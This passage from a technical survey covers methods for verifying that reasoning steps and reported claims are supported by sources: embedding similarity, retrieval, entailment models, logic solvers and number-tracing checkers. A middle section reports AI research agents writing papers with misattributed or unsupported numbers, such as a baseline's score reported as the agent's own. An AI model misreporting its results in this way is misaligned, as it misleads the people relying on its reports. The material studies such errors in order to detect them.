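Ada's average of 0.87 on negated premises is less encouraging than it looks after the previous section's results on negation, because each test had only four candidate pairs and random ranking would average 0.52. Its average on irrelevant premises was also 0.87, but those tests had 16 candidates, and random ranking would average 0.21.

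One failure closely resembles step (b). The premises "If it is Sunday, the store is closed" and "It is Sunday" imply that the store is closed, but Ada ranked this pair tenth of 16. It ranked the same rule combined with "I need to buy groceries" first.

### Why closeness to the sum doesn't prove a deduction

If the vectors all have length 1, the cosine between a step *h* and the sum of premises *p* and *q* is

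$$\cos(p+q,\,h) = \frac{\cos(p,h)+\cos(q,h)}{\sqrt{2+2\cos(p,q)}}$$

The score depends only on how similar the step is to each premise and how similar the premises are to each other. It doesn't measure how "every", "if" or "not" connects them. When both premises are equally similar to the step, pairing them never lowers the score, whether or not the step follows from them.

A check could search all pairs of source sentences for the highest value. With the simple encoder, this helps the false step more than the true one:

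| Step | Best single premise | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Pump A is shut down | 0.58 | 0.62 (P1 and P2) |
| (c) Pump B failed inspection | 0.75 | 0.87 (P3 with P1 or P2) |

The deduction in (b) uses "failed inspection" to connect its premises and then drops it. Addition instead counts the phrase twice, because both premises contain it. Step (c) benefits from addition because it takes "pump B" from one premise and "failed" from another, and the sum contains both.

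The sum also ignores the direction of an argument. Suppose the source said that pump B was shut down. Concluding from this and P1 that pump B failed inspection would be a fallacy, since it may have been shut down for another reason. The simple encoder scores the fallacy 0.75 and the valid deduction 0.62.

An encoder that fully met the definition would avoid these errors for a given pair of premises. The definition compares different conclusions from the same premises, but the main experiments varied only the premises. They never tested "The store is open" against "The store is closed", so good results would not have shown that the encoder could reject a false conclusion.

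Searching pairs takes little extra computing, because the formula reuses similarities that the program can calculate once. The bigger problem is chance matches, since a 200-sentence source has 19,900 pairs, about 100 times the number of single sentences. If we treat the pairs as independent, each pair would have to be about 100 times less likely to match by chance than a single sentence to keep the overall risk the same. A stricter threshold would achieve this but would also reject more sound deductions.

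The program can instead retrieve premises one after another. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022) builds each new query from the claim and the previous proof step, so it can find premises that look irrelevant at first. This requires more encoder runs, and a poor first choice can misdirect later retrievals.

Similarity may still help find premises for another method to check. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) found that ranking by similarity often grouped jointly supporting sentences better than fine-tuned entailment models did, and suggests this is because those models score partial support too low.

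### Later work on combining vectors

More recent encoders handle simple combinations quite well. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that, for models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" represented "red ball" almost as well as the vector for "red-colored ball". Unlike "red ball", which keeps the meaning of both words, a deduction usually leaves out part of its premises.

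*Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings* (Bansal, Mahajan et al., 2025) used GPT-3.5 to merge neighbouring sentences from news articles, then projected each merged sentence's vector onto the plane defined by the vectors of the two originals. For all 16 encoders, the projection usually fell between the two original vectors.

The same thing happened when the third sentence contained only what the other two had in common. The position of the projection therefore doesn't show whether a sentence contains everything the other two say or only their overlap. Projecting also discards the part of the vector outside the plane, so a sentence can land in the middle without being close to either original.

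*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2025) represents each sentence as a subspace instead of a single vector. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin, and a general statement gets a larger one than a specific statement. The score measures how much of the premise's subspace lies inside the hypothesis's, so unlike the cosine, it can change when the two are swapped. The method represents "and" as the intersection of two subspaces and "not" as all directions at right angles to a subspace.

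They tested 600 pairs of a premise and a compound hypothesis, such as "people are eating, and they are not sitting on the grass". Ordinary vectors had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91 when the hypothesis joined two statements with "and". This fell to 0.49–0.69 when the second statement was negated, while the subspaces stayed above 0.90. These results are promising, but every test had a single premise. A check for step (b) would need to combine P1 and P2, one of which is a general rule, and the experiment doesn't show whether intersecting their subspaces would work.

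*Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) represents several premises together. The method uses a language model to separate an argument's premises from its conclusion, and an entailment model to compare both with those of other arguments. But the paper defines an argument as premises that entail their conclusion, so the resulting vectors can show that two arguments are alike but not whether either is valid.

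### Facts missing from the source

Steps that rest on background knowledge, such as "a pump that is shut down moves no water", also get low scores. Whether flagging them is a mistake depends on the task.

If someone asks what a contract requires, a model that adds a notice period has gone beyond the contract, even if the period is standard in the industry. A medical exam question, however, requires outside knowledge. Many other tasks allow common sense but no outside facts about the case.

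The labelling rules should settle this before anyone measures false positives. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instructs a model that audits answers to general questions not to count a correct detail as a hallucination just because the reference answer omits it. Under that rule, a flag on the sentence about water is a false alarm. If the task allows only information from the source, the same flag is correct. Two studies could therefore report different false positive rates for the same check on the same steps.

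The model must not attribute background knowledge to the source. For example, "According to P1, a pump that is shut down moves no water" is a misattributed citation whether or not the model is allowed to use background knowledge.

One fix is to write out the missing premise and then test whether the step follows. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) reports that supplying generated intermediate premises improved accuracy on entailed claims in two datasets. The experiments compared two fixed candidate premises per claim, so they don't show what would happen if a model could write any premise.

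That freedom would be risky, because adding the right premise can make almost any step follow. For example, adding "Every pump inspected on 3 March failed" would make step (c) a valid deduction. A person or program still has to check the added premise.

### Principal knowledge grounding

A separate collection of facts is one way to do that. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, built one for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects:

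1. GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Phi-4 listed the facts needed to answer each question.
2. An encoder, NV-Embed-v2, turned the facts into vectors, and a clustering program grouped similar ones.
3. The program kept the fact closest to the centre of each group.

This produced about 112,000 facts. The method uses embeddings only to remove duplicates. A language model extracts the facts used in a reasoning trace and judges them against the collection. To reduce the cost, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to copy GPT-4o's judgements. Measured against those judgements, its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was about 95–96 out of 100.

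Knowledge precision is the share of facts in the trace that the judge accepts. Knowledge recall is the share of the collection's facts for that question that appear in the trace. If a trace uses five facts, the judge accepts four of them, and the collection lists eight, precision is 80% and recall is 50%.

| Model | Precision, right answers | Precision, wrong answers | Recall, right answers | Recall, wrong answers |
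|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.5% | 87.9% | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98.2% | 60.9% | 75.8% | 49.1% |

Precision is the more useful measure for finding unsupported steps. It differs between right and wrong answers, which suggests that it detects real errors, although some difference is expected because the models wrote the collection to help derive the correct answers. Most facts were acceptable even in wrong answers. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B used all seven listed facts correctly and still chose the wrong option, so a trace can have perfect knowledge precision but still contain a faulty inference.

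Low recall often just means that the reasoning is short. In the same example, another model used three of the seven facts and answered correctly. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to prefer accurate reasoning that used fewer of the listed facts, its recall fell from 82.0% to 74.4%, but its accuracy on MMLU rose from 66.3% to 70.6%.

The collection seems fairly reliable. GPT-4o, with web search, classified 94.1% of about 4,000 sampled facts as true. The researchers reviewed 100 of the 232 it rejected and found that only 33 were wrong. That would put the error rate near 2%, assuming GPT-4o didn't accept many false facts. GPT-4o also helped write the collection, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

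A premise check could use such a collection as a second list and report "supported by background knowledge" separately from "supported by the source". Someone would have to build the list, though. MMLU's questions are known in advance, but a new contract would need new facts, and models writing them could share the errors of the model being checked. Any true fact missing from the list could still cause a false alarm. Matching steps to the list by cosine alone would also bring back the near-copy problem, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would pass because the list contains the sentence about Canberra.

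### Equations, long sentences and remarks

Suppose the source text is "Pump A delivers twelve litres of water a minute", and a model writes "12 × 60 = 720". The step correctly gives the hourly flow, but it shares almost no wording with its premise. This kind of mismatch may partly explain ROSCOE's weak results on MATH and AQUA.

A language model can rewrite the equation as "Pump A delivers 720 litres an hour" to fix this, but the rewrite may add meaning that wasn't in the original step. Alternatively, a program can check the multiplication and look up the inputs in the source separately. It would need to convert "twelve" to 12 and treat the 60 minutes in an hour as background knowledge. The arithmetic check is exact, but the look-up is less reliable because another 12 in the source might be a pressure or a date.

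Long premises can also hide a correct match. With the simple encoder, if a step exactly repeats *k* words of a premise that has *n* different words, the cosine is

$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

A five-word step therefore scores 0.71 against a ten-word premise and 0.35 against a 40-word premise, although both premises contain it in full. Real encoders may give more weight to the important words, but a single vector still has to represent the whole sentence. Splitting the premise into clauses would restore the match, but it could also reduce "Pump A is shut down if it leaks" to "Pump A is shut down". The check would then accept a step that ignores the condition.

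Other facts are spread over several sentences and need a longer comparison window. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives an example with an entailment model. The source sentence says "it was not implemented until 1998", and only the previous sentence shows that "it" is the programming language Plankalkül. The model did not classify the claim as supported when given only the source sentence. With the question and surrounding context added, the input often exceeded the model's 512-token limit.

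*ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) handles this by selecting the parts of the documents most relevant to each claim and fitting them into a 512-token window with the claim. An embedding check could do the same, but it would have to encode a new window for every step instead of reusing the stored source vectors. A larger window can also weaken a match that would be clear if the step were compared with a single sentence.

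A longer window can also create false matches. A window containing P2 and P3 includes both "pump B" and "failed inspection", and with the simple encoder it raises the score of step (c) from 0.75 to 0.87, as adding the two vectors did. Using the longer window only when no single sentence matches well would limit the extra encoding, but any unsupported step that failed the first comparison could still pass the second.

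Remarks such as "Let me check each pump" cause false alarms if they stay in the trace. Suppose a trace contains ten remarks and two unsupported steps, and the check flags those twelve and nothing else. It finds both unsupported steps, but only 17% of its flags are useful. *ORION Grounded in Context* uses a small classifier to remove statements without factual content before comparing the rest with the documents.

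The classifier adds another model run for each unit and may discard a claim that sounds like a remark, such as "Now, since pump B failed, let me look at the rules." Splitting off "pump B failed" first would reduce this risk. A user could also review a random sample of the discarded units to estimate how many claims the filter removes.

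## Real sources cited for the wrong claim

In the pump example, "Pump B failed inspection [P3]" cites a real premise that doesn't support the claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a similar error in research papers written by AI agents. They checked numbers in the papers against result files from the agents' experiments, rather than reasoning steps against premises. In both cases, the record that is supposed to support a claim may exist without supporting it. Most of the numbers have no source label, so a checker also has to work out which record each one relies on.

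*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote a paper on each of 15 open research problems. Every number in a paper had to trace to a log entry. A model judge failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, and in 85 of them it found numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. That verdict doesn't show whether an agent invented a number or took a real one from the wrong experiment.

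### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Annotators saw the text around each number and the three closest matches in the agent's files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
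| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed in the agent's files. The sample overrepresents numbers that an automatic checker had accepted, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed model, but the matching value in the files was a standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's. A third reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match was a timing line for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

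The timing line points to a weakness in the four-in-five figure. Agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something by chance and be labelled "wrong source". When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still occurred somewhere in the files. Unsupported numbers might therefore appear in the files about as often even if agents had invented them all.

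The patterns are better evidence of misattribution. A baseline's score cited in place of the new method's, or one run's result in place of an average, looks like a mix-up rather than a coincidence. The study reports that only a few of the 47 matched an unrelated line, but it does not give the number that fit each pattern.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators from the research team agreed well on 48 numbers (kappa = 0.89), although kappa was 0.75 before one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, five changed, all towards "wrong source", so the 158 traceable claims may include a few errors.

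Other researchers would call many of these errors fabrications. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, uses the word for any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, and applies it to 21.2% of 6,978 claims in AI-generated papers. It classes 206 claims as "result fabrication", and in 86% of these the reported value conflicted with stored logs or other files. Some of those values may have been real results from the wrong run.

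### Matching the context as well as the value

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for the number. In the labelled sample, this test accepted every traceable claim, but also 87–95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the words around each match. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** The program takes each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also keeps the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
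2. **Match the value.** It searches the result files for values that round to the reported number, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749. It ignores the agent's own prose and code, since a number written there is not evidence that an experiment produced it, and skips large blocks of raw data.
3. **Score the context.** It measures how many words the claim shares with each matching entry's name, line and file path, and keeps the best score.
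4. **Try decoys.** It repeats the search with slightly different numbers in the same sentence, to see whether they score as well as the reported one.

If *C* is the set of content words around the claim and *E* is the set around the entry, the context score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose a paper says pump A had a mean flow of 12.4 litres a minute. If we count "pump A" as one word, the claim has five content words: pump A, mean, flow, litres and minute. The entry "pump A mean flow" shares three of them and adds none, so it scores 3/(√5 × √5) = 0.60. The entry "pump B mean flow" shares two and adds one, so it scores 2/(√6 × √5) = 0.37.

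The decoys differ from the claim only in value, by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units of the last decimal place in either direction. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The program then computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of decoys}}$$

The checker certifies a claim if *s* is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1. The researchers chose 0.12 before they labelled any claims. To meet the limit on *p*, the reported value must beat all ten neighbours, which would happen about 1 time in 11 if it were no better than they are. Unlike a conformal threshold, the decoy test needs no labelled errors.

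One paper reports that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. That value matches two entries, and the better match is 0.87487, named "half_chain_entropy_bits". Its context score is 0.38 and no decoy scores as well, so the checker certifies the claim. The annotators also labelled the claim traceable.

One paper says that an encoder for raw sensor data "obtains" 0.1000. This value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match is a training setting with a context score of 0.11, which is 0.01 below the threshold for identifying a source. The checker therefore labels the claim "unattributed", meaning that it found the value but could not identify its source. The annotators labelled the claim "wrong source".

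In these tests, precision is the share of certified claims that are traceable. Recall is the share of traceable claims that the checker certifies, not the share of unsupported claims that it flags. The table shows what each part of the checker contributes on all 211 real claims.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Deliberately wrong values certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value occurs anywhere | 76% | 100% | 87.4% |
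| Context score only | 92% | 60% | 18.9% |
| Decoy test only | 87% | 66% | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoy test | 92% | 49% | 1.3% |

The context score is the main defence against misattribution. The decoy test rejects most wrong numbers that match an entry with similar wording, but adding it doesn't raise precision.

Decoys change only the number, so they can't help the checker detect a real number attached to the wrong thing. Suppose 12.4 occurs only under "pump B mean flow", and none of the decoys occurs anywhere. The claim about pump A then scores higher than every decoy, and its context score of 0.37 is well above 0.12, so the checker certifies it. The full checker certified seven of the 53 unsupported numbers.

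### Embeddings, word overlap and a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried replacing the word-overlap score with the cosine similarity between all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings of the claim's context and each entry's context. They set the embedding threshold on separate claims so that precision on those claims matched the original checker's. For another comparison, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around the number and the three best matches, and had it choose one of the four labels.

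These are the results on the 129 claims that played no part in tuning, 94 of which were traceable:

| Method | Certified | Actually traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, no decoys | 21 | 20 | 95% | 0.21 |
| Embeddings with decoys | 54 | 40 | 74% | 0.43 |
| Word overlap with decoys | 57 | 51 | 89% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 0.97 |
| Word overlap and Claude agree | 52 | 51 | 98% | 0.54 |

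Embeddings without decoys certified 21 claims, compared with 57 for word overlap. Their precision was higher, so a slightly looser threshold might have recovered a few more claims, but the gap is large. With decoys, precision was 74%, while certifying claims at random would give about 73%.

The likely reason is the way results are named in programs. A name such as "rel_l2_std" is unlike ordinary prose, and only its last part distinguishes a standard deviation from a mean. Word overlap treats "std" and "mean" as completely different, but an encoder gives similar vectors to names that differ only in that part.

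Claude certified nearly twice as many claims as word overlap with the same precision, but it also accepted more misattributed numbers. Of all 53 unsupported claims, Claude accepted 19, all of them from the wrong source, while the checker accepted seven. The study's figure of about three times as many comes from this comparison. On the 129 test claims, the difference was smaller, with Claude accepting 11 and the checker six.

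The model's results also depended on the checker's search, because the model was given only the three entries the search ranked highest. Letting the model look through the files itself would be a fairer test of the model alone, but it would cost much more to run.

### Would a stronger encoder or ordinary prose change the result?

The study tested only one small, older encoder. Deng and colleagues found a general weakness with numbers in 13 encoders, but this matters less here because the program matches the value by arithmetic before it compares vectors, so the encoder only has to match the descriptions.

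A newer encoder trained on more code might do this better, and expanding "rel_l2_std" to "standard deviation of relative L2 error" before encoding it might also help. The study tried neither. Even with both changes, "mean error of the baseline" and "mean error of the new method" would still be similar descriptions of different results.

Embeddings have a clearer advantage when a model paraphrases prose. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) traced 71 Chinese answer sentences to web pages, user prompts or the model's own knowledge. On measures of shared words or characters, at least 67 of the sentences scored below the usual thresholds for plagiarism or near-duplicate text. However, those thresholds come from other tasks, and the right source can still rank first with a low score.

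Hou and colleagues' results also show why similarity is weak evidence of support. After they replaced 75% of a text's tokens at random, its cosine similarity to the original was still 0.95. They count this as robustness to rewording, but in a premise check, a sentence's score should fall when most of its content has changed.

Long sources also caused errors. A web page had thousands of sentences and a user's prompt had two or three, so the page often contained a better match by chance. Comparing each answer sentence with every input sentence identified the right type of source 50% of the time on average. First picking the best passage from each document raised this to 73%.

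A source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) used a model to judge citations in web research reports. For frontier models, 81–96% of the cited pages were relevant to the claim, but only 39–77% supported its facts. A similarity score should be reasonably good at judging relevance, which is easier than judging support.

Biomedical answers also cite real papers for claims those papers don't fully support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to real papers. A model judged that only 37.4% fully supported the claim and that 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so these results are better evidence of the problem than of its exact size.

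*SurveyGraph* (2026) tested similarity more directly on sentences from generated literature surveys. It used bge-small-en-v1.5 to compare each sentence with the title of the paper it cited, and concluded that such scores can't replace checking whether the citation is faithful. Even when the comparison included abstracts and some of the papers' text, the cited paper scored higher than an uncited one on the same topic in only 104 of 159 cases.

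Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found that BM25, which matches texts by word overlap, was as good as the best open model they tested at finding a replacement source for a bad citation. But BM25 can't tell support from contradiction, so they still have a separate model verify each replacement.

### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

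The checker left 31 real claims uncertified in the eight papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside for the final test, and the annotators labelled 19 of those claims traceable. Corrected for sampling, the share of uncertified claims that were traceable was 57% in these papers and 72% in the earlier ones. A reader who took "not certified" to mean "wrong" would be mistaken more often than not.

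The comparison on 129 claims can also be read as a test of error detection. If we flag every claim that a method does not certify, its results become:

| Method | Unsupported claims flagged | Traceable claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, no decoys | 34 of 35 (97%) | 74 of 94 (79%) |
| Word overlap with decoys | 29 of 35 (83%) | 43 of 94 (46%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 of 35 (69%) | 3 of 94 (3%) |

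The embedding check catches the most errors because it flags almost everything. Claude misses nearly a third of the errors but raises few false alarms, so it would be the best of the three for someone with little time to review flags. Someone who wants a short list of numbers to trust would do better with the 52 claims that both Claude and the word-overlap checker accepted.

The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. For 13, it had found the right entry, but the context score was slightly too low, often because the sentence reported several numbers. For six, a decoy matched equally well, typically in a dense table of similar results. For the remaining 18, an incorrect entry scored higher than the correct one. None of these causes means that the paper was wrong.

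A low certification rate is also hard to interpret for a whole agent. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra but only 14% in those by Claude Opus 5.5, although 99% of Opus's values appeared somewhere in its files. The benchmark's judge had rated Opus highly, perhaps because it checked only a few headline numbers in each paper. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified claims and found some traceable values in crowded sentences and others that appeared in no file. They hypothesize that many of Opus's other numbers are poorly traceable.

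Strict checks of prose citations produce similar false alarms. Goo and colleagues checked the same answers with five verifiers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Most of the increase came from strict verifiers rejecting sound citations. On a separate set with human labels, the strictest verifier accepted only 25% of the supported claims.

Faithful sentences can also have citation errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in research reports from AI-Q, a system in which several agents pass information to one that writes the final report. About 31% of the writing agent's errors were claims that its input did not support. In the rest, the input supported the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the supporting text had no citation to pass on.

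A checker therefore needs a separate verdict for claims it can't settle. *FABSCORE* has one and used it for 28.8% of claims, because either no relevant code was available or the evidence was insufficient.

Recording each claim's source during writing would leave fewer claims unsettled. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the writing model tags each number with a line in the experiment log, and a program checks whether the two numbers agree to within 5%. Of 639 numbers, 627 passed, and at most four of the 12 failures were real mismatches. But the program compares only the numbers, so a sentence that attributed the baseline's result to the new method would pass if its tag pointed to the baseline's line in the log.

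*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) reduces that risk by matching numbers only within the same experimental condition. It also rejects a draft if a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match. Treating an unverified claim as an error is easier to justify here because the system records every value from its experiments before writing begins, so a missing match has fewer harmless explanations.

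## Combining embeddings with entailment models, logic and model judges

When Claude judged the agents' reported numbers, it was given only the three entries that a fast search had ranked highest. A premise check can divide the work in the same way, using embeddings to select the few source sentences most likely to matter for a step and a slower method to check whether they support it.

### Retrieve first, then decide

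The program ranks the source sentences by their cosine similarity to a step, as before. It then passes the top *k* sentences to the second stage instead of comparing the best score with a threshold.

This is an easier job for embeddings, which only have to place the needed premises in the top *k*, not score a loose paraphrase above a false near copy. For step (b), "Pump A is shut down", even the simple word encoder ranks P1 and P2 above P3. An entailment model that reads P1 and P2 together can then detect that they entail the step. Retrieval also returns relevant sentences for step (c), "Pump B failed inspection", but they don't entail it.

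The two stages can both make mistakes, and the losses multiply. Suppose that the search finds the needed premise for 95% of supported steps, and the second stage accepts 95% of the supported steps whose premise it receives. If it rejects all the others, the share of supported steps that pass is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025$$

Of 950 supported steps, the check would wrongly flag about 93. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise the pass rate above 95%. If a step needs two premises, the search finds each one independently 95% of the time, and the second stage also passes 95%, the overall pass rate drops to 0.95³, about 86%.

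Failed searches mostly cause false alarms rather than missed errors, because an unsupported step has no supporting premise for the search to miss. But a search that misses an exception in the source can cause a missed error. If a later clause exempts pump A from P1 and the search returns only P1 and P2, the second stage will accept step (b), even though the exemption makes it wrong.

### How many premises to retrieve

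A larger *k* makes the list more likely to include the needed premise, but also gives the second stage more irrelevant text. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) measured this on claims from book summaries and answers about news articles, not on reasoning steps. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large retrieved passages, and GPT-4o decided whether they supported each claim. The table covers a subset of 415 claims, except for the costs, which are averages per claim.

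| Passages retrieved | Unsupported claims flagged (books / news) | Supported claims flagged (books / news) | Cost per claim (books / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3% / 54.5% | 28.3% / 12.6% | $0.06 / $0.03 |
| 15 | 64.5% / 47.7% | 19.0% / 7.4% | $0.12 / $0.04 |
| 25 | 61.3% / 40.9% | 21.2% / 6.7% | $0.21 / $0.06 |

With each increase in *k*, GPT-4o flagged fewer supported news claims but also missed more unsupported ones. On the books, 15 passages gave the best results in both columns. The best *k* for single premises may be quite different, since these passages were much longer than a sentence.

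Almost all the cost comes from the second stage. Embedding the whole collection cost $0.02 for the books and $0.17 for the news articles, and the program had to do it only once. At 12 cents a claim, checking a 40-step trace would cost $4.80, though short premises would make each call cheaper.

With a small entailment model, retrieval saves computing time instead. In the earlier example of 40 steps and 200 source sentences, comparing each step with only its five nearest sentences cuts the number of runs from 8,000 to 200. Giving the model all five sentences at once takes 40 runs and lets it combine premises.

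Steps with a very high cosine still need the second stage, because step (e), "Pump A did not fail inspection", and other false near copies would otherwise get through. A program can safely skip that stage for a step that repeats a whole source sentence word for word, because a simple text comparison shows that the source contains it.

### Finding evidence for each part of a claim

The simplest second stage asks a language model whether the source supports the claim. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, tested whether more detailed instructions help. They had the model work through three stages in a single response:

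1. **Decomposition.** The model splits the claim into smaller claims that together have the same meaning.
2. **Attribution and entailment.** For each smaller claim, it looks for evidence in the source and chooses "entailed", "contradicted" or "neutral". Neutral means that the source doesn't settle the matter.
3. **Aggregation.** It accepts the original claim only if every part is entailed.

For the claim "Pump A failed inspection, and the operator reported a leak," the model should match the first part to P2, find no support for the second, and therefore reject the whole claim. Unlike cosine similarity, the three labels also distinguish step (c), which the source neither supports nor contradicts, from step (e), which it contradicts.

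Eliav and colleagues tested models on claims from search-engine answers (ClaimVerify), answers to questions (LFQA) and dialogue summaries (TofuEval). The table shows accuracy for some of the models, first with a plain instruction and then with CLATTER. MiniCheck, a smaller model trained for this kind of task, has only one result per dataset.

| Model | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
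| MiniCheck | 60.2% | 55.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% → 73.8% | 77.6% → 83.2% | 79.0% → 78.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 71.0% → 74.4% | 79.6% → 81.0% | 78.6% → 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6% → 75.6% | 80.6% → 84.4% | 71.2% → 77.0% |
| o4-mini | 73.2% → 80.2% | 85.8% → 86.8% | 80.2% → 81.6% |

The four reasoning models gained 3.8 percentage points on average, about twice as much as the four standard models. All the standard models did worse on the dialogue summaries. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less guidance.

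In a smaller test with 100 examples per dataset, splitting the claim on its own lowered average accuracy across the three datasets from 74.1% to 73.3%. Adding the three labels raised it to 75.0%, and requiring evidence raised it to 76.4%. Splitting claims before checking them is therefore unlikely to help much unless the model also has to find evidence for each part.

Two of the researchers read the reasoning behind a small sample of these judgements. DeepSeek-R1 handled the evidence correctly for 72% of the smaller claims with the plain instruction and 97% with CLATTER. Decomposition still lost part of the original claim in 8% of cases, which is a risk if that part is false.

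The method also has a problem with deductions because it splits a claim into smaller facts and looks for evidence for each. "Pump A is shut down" is already a single fact, so splitting doesn't help, and the model still has to combine P1 and P2 to find support for it. The written reasoning also uses far more tokens than a one-word verdict.

### Translating steps into logic

Logic handles that deduction well. *VeriCoT* uses a language model to translate each step into a formula and a solver, Z3, to test whether the formula follows from what the program has already accepted. For the pumps, the formulas could be:

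$$\text{P1: } \forall x\,\big(\text{Failed}(x) \rightarrow \text{ShutDown}(x)\big) \qquad \text{P2: } \text{Failed}(A)$$

Z3 can prove ShutDown(*A*) from these, so step (b) passes. Step (e) becomes ¬Failed(*A*), which contradicts P2. Step (c) becomes Failed(*B*), which the solver can neither prove nor refute.

In that last case, the program prompts a language model for extra premises from the source or from common sense. It translates them too, discards any that contradict the accepted formulas and tries the proof again. If the proof still fails, it labels the step "ungrounded". It labels a step "untranslatable" if it can't express the step in the solver's language.

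People and models leave many premises unstated, so without the extra premises only 0.6–3.3% of reasoning chains passed across three datasets. But the right extra premise can make almost any step follow, so a second model judges whether each premise attributed to the source is really there. It accepted 96.4% of such premises on ProofWriter's logic puzzles, 93.5% on SARA's tax-law questions and 87.3% on BioASQ's biomedical questions. These percentages are based on the judge's own verdicts, which can be wrong.

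VeriCoT's experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured whole chains. The reported "precision" is the share of verified chains with a correct final answer, not the share of flags that are on bad steps. The last column below can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Dataset | Chains verified | Correct answers, verified chains | Correct answers, other chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
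| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

*VeriCoT* describes verification as a strong predictor of correct answers, which is true for the logic puzzles, but on BioASQ the difference is only about four points. Most chains in the biomedical and legal sets failed verification, and about four in five of those still had the right answer. Some may have contained a bad step, so these aren't necessarily all false alarms. But a user who rejected every unverified chain would discard many correct answers.

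A pass can also mislead, because the solver proves only that one formula follows from others, and a language model wrote all of them. If the model translates "should be shut down" as "is shut down", the proof will be valid but the conclusion will still be unsupported. The advantage over a similarity score is that a person can read the premises and see exactly what the proof assumes.

### Tracing a claim through earlier text

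Some systems write several texts before the final answer. To summarise a book, for example, a model may summarise each chapter and then summarise the summaries. If the final text contains an unsupported claim, comparing it with the book won't show which step introduced the error.

Metropolitansky and Larson's VeriTrail checks a claim in a final summary by working backwards. It first looks for evidence in the texts that the model used to write the summary and has a language model judge the claim. Then it checks the texts from which those were written, and so on towards the book. If the claim agrees with a chapter summary but not with the chapter, the error probably arose in the chapter summary.

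The same idea would suit a model that turns a maintenance report into notes and then reasons from the notes. The model's claim that "Pump B failed inspection" might accurately reflect a note that is itself false. ARES keeps such errors from supporting later steps, while VeriTrail is designed to find the stage that introduced them.

To select evidence, the program numbers every sentence and asks the model to list the relevant ones by number. It discards any number that matches no sentence, so the evidence can't include a nonexistent citation. The model may still select a sentence that doesn't support the claim.

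The full test covered 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. VeriTrail stops after a set number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts, and the user can choose that number to balance missed errors against false alarms. VeriTrail and the retrieval check both used GPT-4o here.

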